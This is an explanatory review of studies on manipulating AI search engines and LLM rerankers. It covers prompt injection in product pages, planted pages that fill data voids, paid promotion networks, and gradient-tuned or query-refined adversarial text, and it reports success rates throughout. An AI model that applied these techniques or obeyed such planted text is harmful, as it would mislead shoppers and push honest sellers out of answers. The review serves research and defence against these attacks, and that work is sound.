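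An attack can also work by removing a rival from the answer. When Bing chose between two comparable fictitious cameras, it recommended both every time. After the researchers planted an attack on one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Since the attacker's camera already appeared in every answer, the whole effect came from Bing dropping the competitor. Nestaas and colleagues know of no clear equivalent in conventional search optimization, where a site has few ways to push a rival down.

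The instructions don't have to be on the page that benefits. In a test with invented news sites, instructions on an unrelated page made Bing cite only the favored outlet in at most 25% of runs, depending on where the unrelated page ranked in the results. Instructions on the favored page itself worked in 95–100% of runs. In 80% of the successful indirect attacks, Bing's answer didn't mention the page that carried the instructions, so an auditor who checked only the cited pages would miss them.

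Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four products and varied how many of the four pages carried an attack. An honest seller could get its product chosen more often by attacking too, however many rivals were already doing so. But as more sellers attacked, all of them ended up being chosen less often than if nobody had.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting although all would do better by cooperating. Suppose, using invented percentages, that ErgoChair and one rival each appear in 90% of answers when both are honest. If only ErgoChair attacks, it rises to 95% and the rival falls to 30%. If both attack, each appears in 50%. The rival prefers 50% to 30%, so it attacks too, and both end up worse off than when they were honest. Shoppers also lose. When Perplexity ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, it often refused to recommend anything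 after encountering several attacks at once. This protects shoppers from a bad recommendation, but it also lets cheating sellers keep an honest seller out of the answer.

Pfrommer and colleagues, working at the same time, used real products. They collected manufacturers' pages for eight products in each of 50 categories and asked a model to recommend products from one category at a time. The first product mentioned scored 8 points, the next 7 and so on, with 0 for a product left out. They then had a second language model write text for the page of the lowest-scoring product in each category, check the resulting answers and revise the text.

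The promoted product gained 3.38 points on average with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4.13 with Mixtral 8x22, 5.00 with GPT-4 Turbo and 6.02 with Llama 3 70B. Because a product that starts low has more room to rise, they also report the gain as a share of the possible gain:

share of possible gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (8 − score before)

A product that climbs from 2 to 7 has gained 5 of the 6 points it could gain, or 83%. GPT-4 Turbo's average was also 83%, and Llama 3 70B's was 96%.

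Pfrommer and colleagues also swapped page texts between products, so that one tablet appeared with another tablet's description. GPT-4 Turbo's ranking depended heavily on the product's name and very little on the text of its page. Surprisingly, adversarial text on a page still moved a product up five places in that model's ranking, so a page can be an effective place for an attack even when its ordinary content hardly matters.

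To test a commercial system, the researchers put the text developed against GPT-4 Turbo on pages they hosted and gave the links to Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that could read the web. Products gained 2.89 points, or 54% of the possible gain. This test was more realistic than pasting text into a model because Perplexity's system fetched and processed the pages itself, although it didn't have to find them.

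All these figures describe systems from 2024. Microsoft acknowledged Nestaas and colleagues' findings and added protections, but the paper does not measure how well they work. OpenAI replaced its plugins, which the group also attacked, with customized versions of ChatGPT called GPTs. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models used in both studies. The 59.4% figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often the same attack would succeed on Bing today, though it is still good evidence that a commercial engine was vulnerable.

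### Whether the page would have reached the model

These tests don't show that the pages would be retrieved without help. Nestaas and colleagues had to tell the engines to search their website, because their pages ranked too low to be found otherwise. They assume that a real attacker would first earn a high ranking by conventional means.

In one test, the researchers did not name the page to be promoted. Their laboratory's main website and its page on the code-sharing site GitHub both ranked in the top five results for the laboratory's name. They added a footnote to the GitHub page calling it the only reliable source on the laboratory's work, then asked several engines about the laboratory. Perplexity and GPT-4o repeated the claim. Bing Copilot and Perplexity often left out the main website, although it was the top search result. So the attack can work even when the engine has to find the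 page through a real search. But few other pages compete to rank for one laboratory's name, far fewer than the thousands that compete for "best office chair".

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Can It Reach the Generator?* They built a small product search system from Amazon listings. A retriever found ten products, Qwen3-8B reranked them, and the same model then recommended three of the top five. The researchers attacked a product that had originally ranked tenth and so would not otherwise have reached the final stage. They ran each attack twice, once with the altered listing guaranteed a place among the ten products to be reranked, and once with it returned to the index, where it had to compete to be retrieved.

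A fixed instruction taken from Qian and colleagues succeeded 43.5% of the time when the listing was guaranteed a place among the ten, but only 14.7% when the retriever had to find it first. The added text was unrelated to the shopper's query, so it weakened the match, and the retriever returned 59% of the altered listings. That loss alone would have cut success to about 26% (0.59 × 43.5%). Success fell further, to 14.7%, because the listings the retriever did return tended to be in worse positions than before.

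Pfrommer and colleagues' method held up better, with its success rate falling from about 57% to 40%. Two versions of CORE, another attack in which a language model writes the text, succeeded in 47% and 54% of full runs. One of them did slightly better in the full system than with a guaranteed place among the ten. Text that stays close to the shopper's query can help a page both during retrieval and afterwards.

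The objection therefore holds for crude instructions but is much weaker against text written with the query in mind. It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial engines. Yin and colleagues tested one small model, chosen partly because it was known to be vulnerable, and their listings had no customer ratings, sales figures or brand reputation. A real shop's search system could use such signals, which sellers can't easily forge, to keep out manipulated listings.

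### Attacks on the ranking itself

A language model used as a reranker reads documents before the answer-writing model does, and the same kinds of text can mislead it. Qian and colleagues tested this with passages from a standard search benchmark. They showed a model two or more passages, noted which one it judged most relevant, and added an instruction to a passage it had not chosen. The instruction either replaced the task with a different one or kept the task but redefined what counted as relevant. The attack succeeded if the model switched to the altered passage.

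GPT-4.1-mini switched its choice in at least 97% of comparisons between two passages, whichever instruction a passage carried. The smaller Qwen3-8B switched in about 91% of cases when the instruction replaced the task, but in only about 27% when it redefined relevance. Qian and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had already examined that conclusion in an earlier paper, *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. They repeated the experiments and got similar rates in most settings, then added more models. The table averages their published rates over both kinds of instruction, for choices between two passages and among four, with the text in the same position each time. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

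| Model family | Average attack success by size |
|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 0.8B: 6%; 3B: 5% |
| Gemma-3 | 1B: 7%; 4B: 49%; 12B: 93%; 27B: 89% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 72%; 1.7B: 62%; 8B: 69%; 14B: 93%; 32B: 94% |
| Llama-3.3 | 70B: 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Size not published: 99% |

Larger models were generally easier to attack, though not with every increase in size. This is likely because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. The smallest Gemma model resisted the attacker's instructions, but probably only because it could barely do the task. When Yin and colleagues had it rerank search results without any attack, it did worse than a simple keyword method.

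Flan-T5, an older model family from Google, is the real exception, as it ranked documents competently and almost never switched. Its encoder first processes the whole input, with every word able to influence every other, and a separate decoder then writes the output, whereas the other models process text strictly from left to right. Yin and colleagues think this design may explain the resistance, but they did not separate its effect from that of differences in training. Flan-T5 also failed to produce usable output when they asked it to order a whole list. An operator could still use such a model for reranking and a more capable one for writing the answer, though the second model would need its own protection.

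A switched choice does not always harm the final ranking, because the model may only have swapped one irrelevant passage for another. Yin and colleagues therefore measured ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible order. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.73 without an attack and between 0.07 and 0.30 with one. The keyword method that supplied its candidates scored 0.51. Flan-T5's larger version stayed at about 0.7 throughout. However, the attacks altered every irrelevant document among the candidates. No single seller controls all of its competitors' pages, and Yin and colleagues call the conditions unrealistic. The scores show the worst case for an operator and are little evidence of what one manipulated page could do.

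*Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) tested the effect of text that imitates relevance on five retrievers, four rerankers and two language models that grade how relevant a passage is. Tamber and Lin first inserted the query into random, unrelated passages. When they repeated the query three times, the retrievers ranked the unrelated passage first for 12–20% of queries and the rerankers for 16–29%. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, almost never graded such passages as relevant.

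They then did the reverse, adding a random, unrelated sentence to a passage that did answer the query. GPT-4o gave the altered passage a perfect score 31–53% of the time, depending on where the sentence was placed, and one of the top two scores at least 94% of the time. Some of those scores are defensible, since the passage still answers the query. But if the added sentence is an advertisement or a hidden instruction, a high relevance score can bring it into the context of the model that writes the answer.

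GPT-4o penalized hateful sentences more than random ones of similar length. It gave perfect scores to 41% of passages with hateful sentences and 63% of passages with random ones. Most of the retrievers and rerankers made no such distinction. Larger models were not consistently more resistant either. The larger of two BGE retrievers ranked a passage with an added sentence first for 8.7% of queries, compared with 2.5% for the smaller one.

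### Newer models resist commands better than claims

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, the newest models in any of these experiments. They asked each model for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and tour operators in real cities and saved the web pages its search found. They then edited the saved copy of one page and gave the model the same pages again in the same order, so any consistent change in the ranking could be traced to the edit.

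SIREN uses one language model to generate edits and another to identify where the chosen business ranks. It tries each of 23 techniques up to 20 times. The attacker can see the answers but not the weights. The business was missing from the original list in seven of the eight combinations of question and model, and ranked third in the other.

SIREN got the business to first place in 62 of 124 trials. When the researchers repeated the questions 160 times with unedited pages, the business never came first, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also tested each of the 62 successful edits ten more times in new sessions. The business came first in 94% of these repeats with Haiku 4.5 and 58% with Sonnet 5.

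The 50% success rate counts the best of up to 20 attempts. Only 12 of the 124 trials (about 10%) succeeded on the first. A site owner's chance of success is therefore closer to 10% with a single edit and closer to 50% with repeated testing.

The kind of text mattered more than how well SIREN hid it. Caville and colleagues ran all 23 techniques on two of the four questions. Counting their published results by type gives these totals for first place:

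| Type of text | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | 5 of 16 trials | 0 of 16 trials |
| Claims presented as page content | 23 of 30 trials | 12 of 30 trials |

Instructions and claims did not always appear in the same parts of the page, but claims also did better when Caville and colleagues compared the two in the same location. This reverses a 2024 finding by Nestaas and colleagues that explicit instructions were the most effective method against search engines. Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the instructions as an attempt at manipulation and named the page they came from. It did not reliably do this for invented rankings and endorsements, which look like what any review site might publish.

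The totals don't show whether Sonnet 5 is safer than Haiku 4.5, because the two models had found different pages and ran with different settings. On the two questions that SIREN tested with only its eight most promising techniques, they tied at 11 of 16. A test that gave both models identical pages provides a better comparison. For one question, edits developed against Haiku put the business first in every repeat with Haiku but in only 17.5% of repeats with Sonnet. Edits developed against Sonnet worked 83% of the time on Sonnet and every time on Haiku. Haiku was thus easier to influence, even with text written for Sonnet. Sonnet 5 is newer and had extra reasoning enabled, and the test can't show which difference made it harder to influence.

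Because Caville and colleagues supplied the pages, they did not test whether the edited page would still have been retrieved. The pages did at least come from real searches, and each edit changed only part of a page that already mentioned the business.

One of their examples shows how hard it can be for users to notice such an edit. A tour operator's page contained an invented rating. When Sonnet 5 ranked the operator second, its answer attributed the rating to the company, which "markets itself as" top-rated. Two attempts later, Sonnet 5 ranked the operator first and presented the invented rating as fact.

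## Manipulation on the live web

On the live web, a manipulated page can influence an answer only if the engine finds it. Several groups have tested this by publishing false pages and asking commercial engines about them, and one has traced a network of paid articles that the engines already cite. A single page can be enough when few others have written about the question, but when many have, even a large campaign may fail to get its product into the answer.

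### Questions that few pages answer

A data void is a query about which people have written so little that a few pages can supply the whole answer. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe et al., 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks whether an invented supplement called Ulvexa is safe for children. If every page about Ulvexa comes from someone trying to sell it, the engine has no other sources to use. A conventional results page would at least show the parent an odd mix of blogs and forums, whereas a fluent answer can hide how thin the evidence is.

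Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, demonstrated the problem by spending 20 minutes writing a web page about a hot dog eating championship that never took place. Newser reports that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the made-up claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

Ahrefs, which sells search optimization software, ran a larger test in December 2025 with an invented maker of luxury paperweights. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes three planted stories that contradicted one another and the brand's official FAQ. Ahrefs put 56 questions to eight AI platforms, and almost all the platforms used some of the planted material, according to PPC Land's *what ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about ai search*. But because the company didn't exist, its FAQ was also fictitious, and no engine could have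 checked the FAQ or the stories against an independent source.

Guerra and colleagues ran the most systematic test. They invented 56 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, checked that each fell into a data void, where searches return little or no relevant information, and published one page for each. Some claims attached a false detail to a recent event, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. Others involved a made-up term, an outdated term, an unfamiliar name for a familiar idea or a conspiracy theory. The researchers then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. They analyzed the 504 answers collected 25 days after they published the pages.

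The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. In 144 answers the engine cited the page, in 5 it used the page's content without a link, and in 7 it only listed the page as a source. A citation counted as a success for the attacker even if the answer cast doubt on the claim, which happened in 40 of the 149 answers that cited or used a page. The engines therefore presented planted content without warning in 109 answers, or 22% of the total.

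The planted page appeared in 28% of answers to skeptical questions, compared with 31% for neutral questions and 34% for excited ones, but these differences could be due to chance. Answers that cited or used the page included a warning more often after skeptical questions (41%) than after neutral ones (16%).

Every question Guerra and colleagues asked contained the planted terms or claims. They asked the equivalent of "Is Ulvexa safe for my child?" rather than "Which supplements are safe for children?" They assumed that someone had already persuaded the user to look into the topic, perhaps in a parents' forum. The 31% success rate therefore applies only to users who ask such questions, and the researchers did not estimate how many would.

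To limit harm, the researchers used invented people and organizations, avoided medical advice and did not promote the pages. They took all the pages offline when the experiment ended.

Data voids may also explain some apparent propaganda successes. Guerra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alyukov and colleagues, who associated chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked websites with a lack of other sources, not with the volume of material those websites publish. A false answer is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign, because a void can also fill by accident. A writer for Search Engine Journal describes an AI answer about a Google ranking update that never happened, and suspects that AI-written sites had copied the error from one another.

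### When other pages compete

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted articles do as well on topics with more competition. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on nine public platforms. A third of the articles described a made-up concept, a third promoted a made-up product, and a third took a position on a subject that people already discuss. Each contained distinctive phrases that the researchers could recognize in an answer. They questioned ten engines for seven days. Four (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) mainly serve the English-language web, and the other six mainly serve the Chinese-language web.

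| Topic of the articles | Engines that cited one within a week | Answers citing one, from the first day an engine did so | Answers repeating a planted phrase, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

All four English-language engines cited the made-up concept, the headline result in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026).

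The last two columns overstate the articles' success because they leave out engines that never cited an article and the days before an engine's first citation. Over the full week and all ten engines, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted phrase. If each topic accounted for a third of the answers, the engines cited an article in about 39% of answers on the concept, 9% on the product and 5% on the opinion.

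The product result may reflect the questions asked. A search for the product's name should have found only the planted articles, because nobody else had written about it. But the questions moved from whether the product suited a need to comparisons and buying decisions, which pages about real products can help answer. Whether there is a void therefore depends on the question as well as the name. But Liu and colleagues tested only one topic of each kind, so something particular to the product or its articles could also explain the difference.

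Engines also differed in how much they took from the articles they cited. Perplexity cited an article on the made-up concept in 37% of its answers from the day it first cited one, but it never repeated a planted phrase. ChatGPT cited one in 35% of its answers and repeated a phrase in 10%. Grok cited one in 94% and repeated a phrase in 53%. Counting only citations would make Perplexity and ChatGPT look about equally vulnerable.

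The type of void also mattered in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, where claims attached to recent events did best and conspiracy theories did worst. Recent events may have an advantage because search engines favor fresh pages, and questions that presuppose a conspiracy may trigger the engines' safeguards. The researchers could not confirm either explanation.

Liu and colleagues wrote their articles to comply with the platforms' rules and did not use fake accounts to boost them. They also reported the weaknesses they found to the affected parties.

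### Where the false text appears

In the data-void experiment, the site hosting a page had a larger effect on whether the page appeared in answers than anything else the researchers varied. Guerra and colleagues put some pages on a website that was more than six years old and already had links from other sites. They put others on new sites, and notified Google about only some of the new sites. The table shows how often the planted page appeared in the answers.

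| Host | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, Google notified | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, Google not notified | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 135 answers about claims in the bottom row included a planted page, so users were fully protected when the pages failed to reach the index, at least for the 25 days of the test. Using an established site helped the manipulation a great deal with Gemini but not with ChatGPT. Each row covers only 15 to 21 claims, and the claims differ from row to row, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

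An attacker without an established site can post on someone else's. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 17,211 citations from the same ten engines and found that the citations were concentrated on a small number of sites. The 20 most cited sites received 20.5% of the citations from DeepSeek and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, an assistant made by the Chinese search company Baidu. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms associated with frequently cited sites. The barriers to doing so were low or medium on 15 of them. Reddit was among the harder platforms because its communities restrict new accounts and readily delete posts.

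Liu and colleagues tested whether the choice of platform matters. For five pairs of obscure topics, they published matching articles on platforms that the engines cited often and on ones they cited rarely. The articles on frequently cited platforms appeared in answers sooner. The best result on a rarely cited platform took 20 posts, and a self-hosted blog had no citations after a week even with 40 posts. The new sites in the data-void experiment earned citations within 25 days, so a week may be too short for an unknown site.

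An attacker may not need to create a new page. Almost anyone can comment on a forum thread or edit a wiki, and AI answers often use this user-generated content as evidence. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this risk in deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open agents. The agents' search queries varied, but the same forum threads and videos kept appearing in the results. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

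Zhang and colleagues considered it unethical to post false recommendations on real forums, so they simulated the attack. The agents searched the live web, and whenever a search returned a chosen page, the researchers' software added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the short excerpt that the agent received. The attack had no effect unless the search returned that page. The share of reports that mentioned the invented name is therefore the product of two rates:

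| Agent | Search returned the chosen page | Report named the invented entity, given that | Reports naming it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The overall rates probably overstate what one forum comment could do. They apply only if moderators leave the comment up and the search engine includes it in the excerpt, and a long thread contains plenty of other text to choose from. To address the second condition, Zhang and colleagues added a longer passage to the end of complete Reddit threads, where it made up less than 4% of the text the agents received. With three threads altered per topic, 18% to 31% of the reports still named the invented entity. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model than those behind current commercial products.

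The attack's success depended on the topic. For two sets of questions about supplements, few forum pages came up repeatedly, and the altered page almost never reached the agents. In a separate test with a more varied set of 460 supplement questions, 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist. For cryptocurrency questions, the altered page often reached the agents, but they named the invented currency in at most 30% of those cases.

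Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on commercial agents, but they compared the agents' citations. User-generated content accounted for 12.1% of the citations in reports from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in those from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's agent therefore seems less exposed to this attack, although it may read forum pages that it doesn't cite.

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about supplements said that people were already trying to influence AI answers through their forums, and the moderators changed their practices. The news site 404 Media also reported on manipulation of Reddit in June 2026. Southern (2026) points out in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that the paper shows why Google's ban on manipulating its AI answers is difficult to enforce at the source.

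### Whether the writing matters

Before writing their planted pages, Guerra and colleagues examined which features of ordinary pages are associated with retrieval and citation. They took 282 questions from BrowseComp, a public set of difficult questions that require web search, and recorded which pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited. A language model then checked each page for 15 features. The researchers used a regression to estimate how strongly each feature was associated with retrieval and with citation, holding the other 14 constant.

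The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 2 would turn a 20% chance of retrieval (odds of 1 to 4) into a 33% chance (odds of 1 to 2), and a ratio below 1 means retrieval is less likely. The table lists nine of the features, with a dash where the association could easily be due to chance.

| Feature of the page | Odds ratio for retrieval | Odds ratio for citation, once retrieved |
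|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics near the top | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| References in the text | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Safety guidance | 1.25 | – |
| Summary near the top | – | 1.32 |
| Authoritative tone | – | 0.75 |
| Explanations in plain language | – | 0.53 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Keyword stuffing | 0.37 | – |

Among the other six, expert quotations, clear information about the author or publisher, and requests for passwords were associated with less retrieval. The remaining three (promotional wording without facts, unverified downloads, and unsupported claims of exclusivity) had no clear association with either outcome.

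Statistics and references also helped in the 2023 experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, but the result for fluent prose contradicts that experiment. BrowseComp questions are about obscure facts, such as the details of a particular football match, and the pages that contain them may often be tables or lists rather than prose. The regression compares different pages and cannot show what would happen if someone rewrote one, so the result doesn't mean that making a page less fluent would help.

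The planted pages provided a better test, because the researchers decided which of them would have the features. They included the five features that looked most useful (technical terms, statistics, references, an early summary and safety guidance) in 46 pages and left all five out of the other 10. The features made no detectable difference. Guerra and colleagues could rule out a doubling of the odds of success, but with only 10 pages in the smaller group they could not rule out a smaller benefit. When only one page addresses a question, how well it is written may have little effect on whether the engine uses it.

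### Campaigns for sale

Companies already sell this kind of publishing. Liu and colleagues paid one GEO vendor $14 to promote a fabricated research topic. The vendor published 13 posts on five platforms, and within an hour one engine cited a post and repeated phrases that were not in its earlier answers. This shows that the service can work, but a single purchase on an invented topic is little evidence of how often it does.

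China's state broadcaster ran a similar demonstration on its annual consumer-rights program in March 2026. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that within days, a paid service got major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category.

Tang and colleagues mapped a working network of this kind. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for the names of other brands those accounts promoted, found more accounts promoting the same brands, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it showed signs of coordination, such as copying other accounts' titles or posting about a brand on the same day as other accounts. By 23 October 2026 they had linked 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. They analyzed 1,985 of them, which had published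 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion.

Only the two articles the researchers ordered are certain to have been paid for. They inferred the rest, and their method may include too many accounts. In a hand-checked sample, it correctly accepted 60 of 65 network accounts but also accepted 5 of 7 unrelated ones. But they estimate that their searches missed about a third of the accounts they could have found on Bilibili, the study's main platform.

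Nearly all the smaller brands in the network sell ordinary goods and services, from skincare to exam preparation. The typical network account on Bilibili has nine followers, so its articles are unlikely to be meant for regular readers. Between 2024 and 2025, ranked lists and articles on which brand to choose grew from 16% to 57% of the promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts.

One client, a bicycle brand, appeared in 1,185 articles from 188 accounts. Many of the articles described the industry as having "one king and four queens", with the brand as king. When Tang and colleagues asked Wenxin to rank road bikes, it repeated this hierarchy in two of three runs. Google's AI Overviews called an established rival the king and attributed the brand's claim to commercial promotion.

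In October 2026, the researchers asked nine engines for recommendations in nine categories that the network targets. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Adding apparent copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%, and adding every page that named the client raised it to 20%, though that figure includes genuine coverage of the brands. Counting only pages written by the network's accounts, the share for Wenxin was 18%, partly because it often cites a publishing platform that Baidu owns. The share for ChatGPT was zero, even with apparent copies included. The researchers chose questions that the network was trying to influence, so these shares are not estimates for AI search as a whole.

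A second test measured how often the engines named the network's clients. It covered 14 brands with sustained campaigns and produced 334 answers from eight engines. The answers named the client 52% of the time and the category's leading brand 68% of the time. With so few categories, the gap could be due to chance. In five categories, at least 79% of the answers named the client, but in four others, including cat food and air conditioners, at most 17% did.

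The number of articles about a brand did not predict how often the engines named it, either among these 14 clients or in a separate test of 40 others. That is some evidence against publishing more articles, but the campaigns may still have helped. Brands that struggle to get noticed may buy more articles, which would hide a real benefit. The 52% doesn't prove that the campaigns worked either, since nobody knows how often the engines would have named the same brands without them. Tang and colleagues describe all these results as associations.

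The campaigns had trouble hiding bad news. For one stock-advisory client, 19 of 25 answers mentioned a regulatory penalty, although the network had published articles defending the firm.

Public exposure changed the network's methods more than its activity. The number of accounts posting each month did not fall after the March broadcast, but ranking titles dropped from 50% of promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The researchers limited their involvement to the two harmless articles, read public pages without interacting with the accounts, and used pseudonyms for accounts and clients.

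Some companies try to influence assistants without going through search. In February 2026 Microsoft reported on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, in which a "Summarize with AI" button on a website passes hidden instructions to the visitor's assistant when clicked. Virji (2026), in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, warns that hidden instructions are already influencing which vendors assistants recommend. But the presence of such a button shows only that a company is trying to influence assistants. Measuring its effect would require comparing an assistant's recommendations with and without the instructions.

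### Easy and hard targets

A shopper who asks about a technical term that only ErgoChair uses is much easier to mislead than one who asks for the best office chair, because the retailer's own pages may be the only evidence about that term. When the question is about the best office chair, those pages compete with reviews, forum threads and rival shops, and publishing more pages may not help the retailer.

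Manipulation is easier when the planted text is on an established site or open platform that the engine already cites, particularly if the user's question repeats the planted wording. It is harder when the text is on a new site that search engines haven't found, or when independent sources contradict it. A claim may also succeed on one engine and fail on another, so a result from Wenxin or Grok is a poor guide to how ChatGPT will respond.

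The evidence is weakest for the questions that matter most to sellers. Controlled tests on live engines mostly used invented topics, partly because false claims about real products or treatments could harm people. The data on real shopping questions come from campaigns that weren't randomly assigned. Nobody yet knows how often a paid campaign changes the answer to a question like "What is the best office chair?"

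## Whether access to model weights makes attacks stronger

The attacks described so far needed no access to a model's weights. With an open model, which anyone can download, attackers can also use gradients to calculate how each word on a page affects the output. In published comparisons on language models, text that researchers tuned this way has usually gained less than text they revised after querying the target, even though access to the weights should make attacks stronger. The tuned text has also mostly transferred poorly to closed models. Retrievers look more vulnerable to it. None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of having the weights, because the attackers also differed in what else they knew and in the kind of text they produced.

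### What a gradient adds

Suppose ErgoChair's GEO firm wants to improve a 30-word text on the product page, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 entries. The firm could replace a single word in about 3 million ways, and one gradient calculation roughly estimates the effect of each. A firm that can only query the engine would learn nothing from most of its tests, because the chair would stay in sixth place. With the weights, the firm can calculate the exact probability that the answer names ErgoChair first, so it can detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% even when the visible answer stays the same. But the gradient estimates may no longer hold if the model or anything in its context changes, including the operator's instructions, the rival products and their order.

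### Early attacks on open models

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) used a gradient method that other researchers had designed to make models break their safety rules. They gave Llama-2, an open model from Meta, a list of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked it for affordable ones. They tuned a string of text in one machine's listing so that the model would name that machine first.

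One of the promoted machines cost $199 and almost never appeared in the recommendations. With the tuned string it usually came first, and one answer described it as "relatively inexpensive", although the list included a French press for $29. The other machine cost $89 and usually ranked second without the string, which often moved it to first.

These results depended on the order of the list. Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the products in 200 further trials, using a string they had tuned on a fixed order. The string improved the expensive machine's rank in only about 40% of the trials and made no difference in nearly all the others. For the cheaper machine, it lowered the rank about as often as it improved it. Strings tuned on shuffled lists were more reliable, so an attacker can prepare for variation they expect.

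The string was a jumble of word fragments and punctuation that anyone reading the listing would have noticed. The researchers tested only open models. They cited earlier work in which similar strings affected GPT-4 as evidence that such strings might work on other models, but that work was about safety rules, not product rankings.

### Making the text look natural

Later methods tried to raise a product's rank with readable text. StealthRank, published in 2025, searches for text that promotes the product, sounds fluent and avoids obvious promotional words. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Rank Anything First, which also balances rank against readability but chooses the text one word or word fragment at a time.

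Xing and colleagues compared the three methods on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each model ranked ten books, cameras or coffee machines, which were listed in shuffled order. Without any added text, a product's average rank should be about 5.5, the middle of the list. The table averages their published ranks over all 12 combinations of model and product type. It also shows perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, for the texts tuned on Llama-3.1-8B.

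| Method | Average rank | Text perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Rank Anything First | 3.65 | 11–16 |
| StealthRank | 5.66 | 50–76 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's method | 6.23 | 92–151 |

Rank Anything First moved products up by almost two places, while the older methods did no better than the expected average rank of 5.5. That baseline was assumed rather than measured, and Xing and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. But a control on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the gain was real. Products had an average rank of 5.81 with text tuned only to sound natural and 3.69 with text tuned for both rank and readability, so making the listing longer was not enough to raise a product's rank.

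People who compared pairs of texts found those from Rank Anything First more natural and less suspicious than those from StealthRank. One Rank Anything First text claimed that a book had won a major literary prize, and the method doesn't check whether such claims are true. In this case, the gradient led to fabricated evidence of a kind that a dishonest seller could have written without it.

The researchers also tested whether camera listings they had tuned on Llama-3.1-8B worked on other models. The listings' average rank was 3.37 on Llama-3.1-8B and between 3.32 and 3.92 on the other three open models, so nearly all the effect carried over. On GPT-5.1, a closed OpenAI model from November 2025, their average rank was 5.76. The average rank of StealthRank's texts went from 5.20 to 5.95.

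Xing and colleagues interpret the GPT-5.1 result as partial effectiveness because their method did slightly better than StealthRank. But 5.76 is slightly worse than the 5.5 they expect with no added text. A small gain can't be ruled out without GPT-5.1's ranking of the original listings, but nothing in the figures suggests one. The researchers don't claim that the method works reliably on closed models, and they call such attacks an open problem.

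### Gradients and queries against closed models

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on the same closed models in *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search*. Their system, CORE, produced the texts that held up well when Yin and colleagues made altered listings compete for retrieval.

They took 200 products in each of 15 categories from Amazon and collected the ten results that Amazon's search returned for each. The models received each list and recommended products from it. The product to promote was always last in the list. Without any added text, it never reached the top five, because the models largely kept the order of the list.

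In the gradient version, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B as a surrogate. They gave it examples of the closed model's rankings to imitate, then used it to tune a short string. In the query version, a language model wrote an argument or a customer review in favor of the product. The researchers submitted the altered list to the closed model, and the model that had written the text revised it based on the resulting ranking.

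The surrogate's strings typically put the product first in 33% to 37% of cases on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. The best query-based text did so in 80.3% of cases on average. Jin and colleagues report that, on all four closed models, the query-based texts also did better than texts that earlier methods, including StealthRank and Rank Anything First, had produced with Llama-3.1-8B.

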